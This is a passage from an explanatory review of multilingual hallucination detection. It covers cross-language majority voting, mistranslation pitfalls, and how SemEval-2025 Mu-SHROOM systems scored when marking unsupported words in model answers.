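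A majority vote can also discard a correct answer that the model knows in only one language. If the model knows a local fact in Portuguese but guesses the same plausible name in most other languages, the vote selects the guess. On ECLeKTic, the right answer appeared in at least one language for 79 percent of the questions, but the best selection method chose it for only 54 percent. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, so the 79 percent somewhat overstates what the model knows.

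### Mistranslated questions and local answers

The "crust" example in MKA was harmless because the other answers outvoted it. A mistake in the question is more serious because the model may then correctly answer a different question. In the same example, NLLB's German version replaced the option "visual system" with "synapse". The right answer, "cortex", was still on the list, but if the mistake had replaced it, a mismatch would not have been evidence of what the model knew. Grading answers by meaning instead of spelling would keep some harmless differences from counting as mismatches, but it can't fix a question whose meaning has changed.

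Some answers differ across languages because they depend on where the user is. Suppose an American asks in English which number to call for the police, without naming a country. The right answer is 911. But if the question is translated and the model treats each language as a clue to where the user lives, it may answer 110 in German, Japanese and Chinese, since that is the police number in Germany, Japan and China. Three languages would then agree on the wrong answer for this user. Adding "in the United States" to the question before translating it would solve the problem, but the system first has to recognise that the answer depends on location.

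### Marking the false words in 14 languages

MKA and Rowen judge whole answers, but in Mu-SHROOM, a competition at the SemEval workshop in 2025, researchers tried to find the unsupported words within an answer. For *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Vázquez, Mickus and others (2025) wrote questions from Wikipedia pages in 14 languages, including English, Chinese, Basque and Farsi, and collected answers from 38 open models. They favoured answers that seemed to contain errors. At least three people then marked the parts of each answer that Wikipedia didn't support.

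The main score is intersection over union (IoU), which compares the characters a system marks, $P$, with those that most annotators marked, $G$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

If annotators mark 20 characters and a system marks 30, including 15 of those 20, the system's IoU is 15/35, or 43 percent. A second score is the correlation between the system's probabilities and the share of annotators who marked each character.

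The annotations that the 43 teams tried to match were imperfect. Overlap between annotators ranged from 49 percent in English to 87 percent in Italian, partly because more people marked the English answers, which gave more chances to disagree. The scores are therefore a poor basis for comparing languages. Vázquez and colleagues also report that even the best systems did no better than chance on the hardest items.

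In *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2025) had Llama 3.2 3B answer each question 20 times. They cut the original answer into overlapping pieces of 4 to 7 words and marked those that the 20 new answers contradicted or rarely repeated. Llama hadn't necessarily written the original answer, so the method partly tests whether a second, small model gets the fact right. They also sampled at a very low temperature, which keeps answers similar and probably hid some of Llama's uncertainty.

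Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Local*, used small models that each specialise in one language. They reasoned that a false statement about a Spanish king should surprise a model trained on Spanish text more than models trained on other languages. All the models read the same answer, and the researchers measured how unexpected each word was to each model. The score for a word $w$ is

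$$H(w) = \beta \cdot D(w) + (1 - \beta) \cdot A(w)$$

where $D$ measures how far the relevant "local" models differ from the others in their surprise, $A$ reflects surprise across all the models, and $\beta$ is about 0.5. A larger language model decides which specialists are relevant and extends each suspicious word to a full phrase.

The table compares both entries with a baseline that marks every character as false.

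| IoU (%) | Mark everything | Sampling | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 28 | 40 | 42 |
| Catalan | 24 | 32 | 38 |
| Farsi | 20 | 31 | 33 |
| Spanish | 19 | 21 | 24 |
| Basque | 37 | 42 | 31 |
| English | 35 | 37 | 30 |
| Swedish | 54 | 40 | 38 |
| Chinese | 48 | 47 | 13 |
| Average of all 14 (calculated) | 34 | 37 | 31 |

Sampling beat the baseline in 11 of the 14 languages, though often only slightly, and the specialised models beat it in only four. On average, the specialised models scored lower than marking everything, although Creo and colleagues describe their scores as higher. The models' very low score in Chinese may reflect the method's reliance on separate words, since Chinese is written without spaces between words. On the correlation score, where marking everything scores about zero, sampling averaged 0.28 and the specialised models 0.26. Both methods therefore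 had some ability to detect which words were false, but located them imprecisely.

Creo and colleagues point out that a specialist Spanish model may be no help with a Hindi answer about a Spanish king, because it can't read Hindi. Translating the answer would solve this, but could introduce errors and make it harder to mark the right words in the original.

Other teams did better with larger panels or outside information. *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi, 2025) used one model to flag passages as possibly false and three others to vote on them, and came first in Arabic and Basque. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025) added outside knowledge to a consistency check and reached an average IoU of 53 percent. An outside source can expose a mistake that a model makes in every language, if the source is correct.
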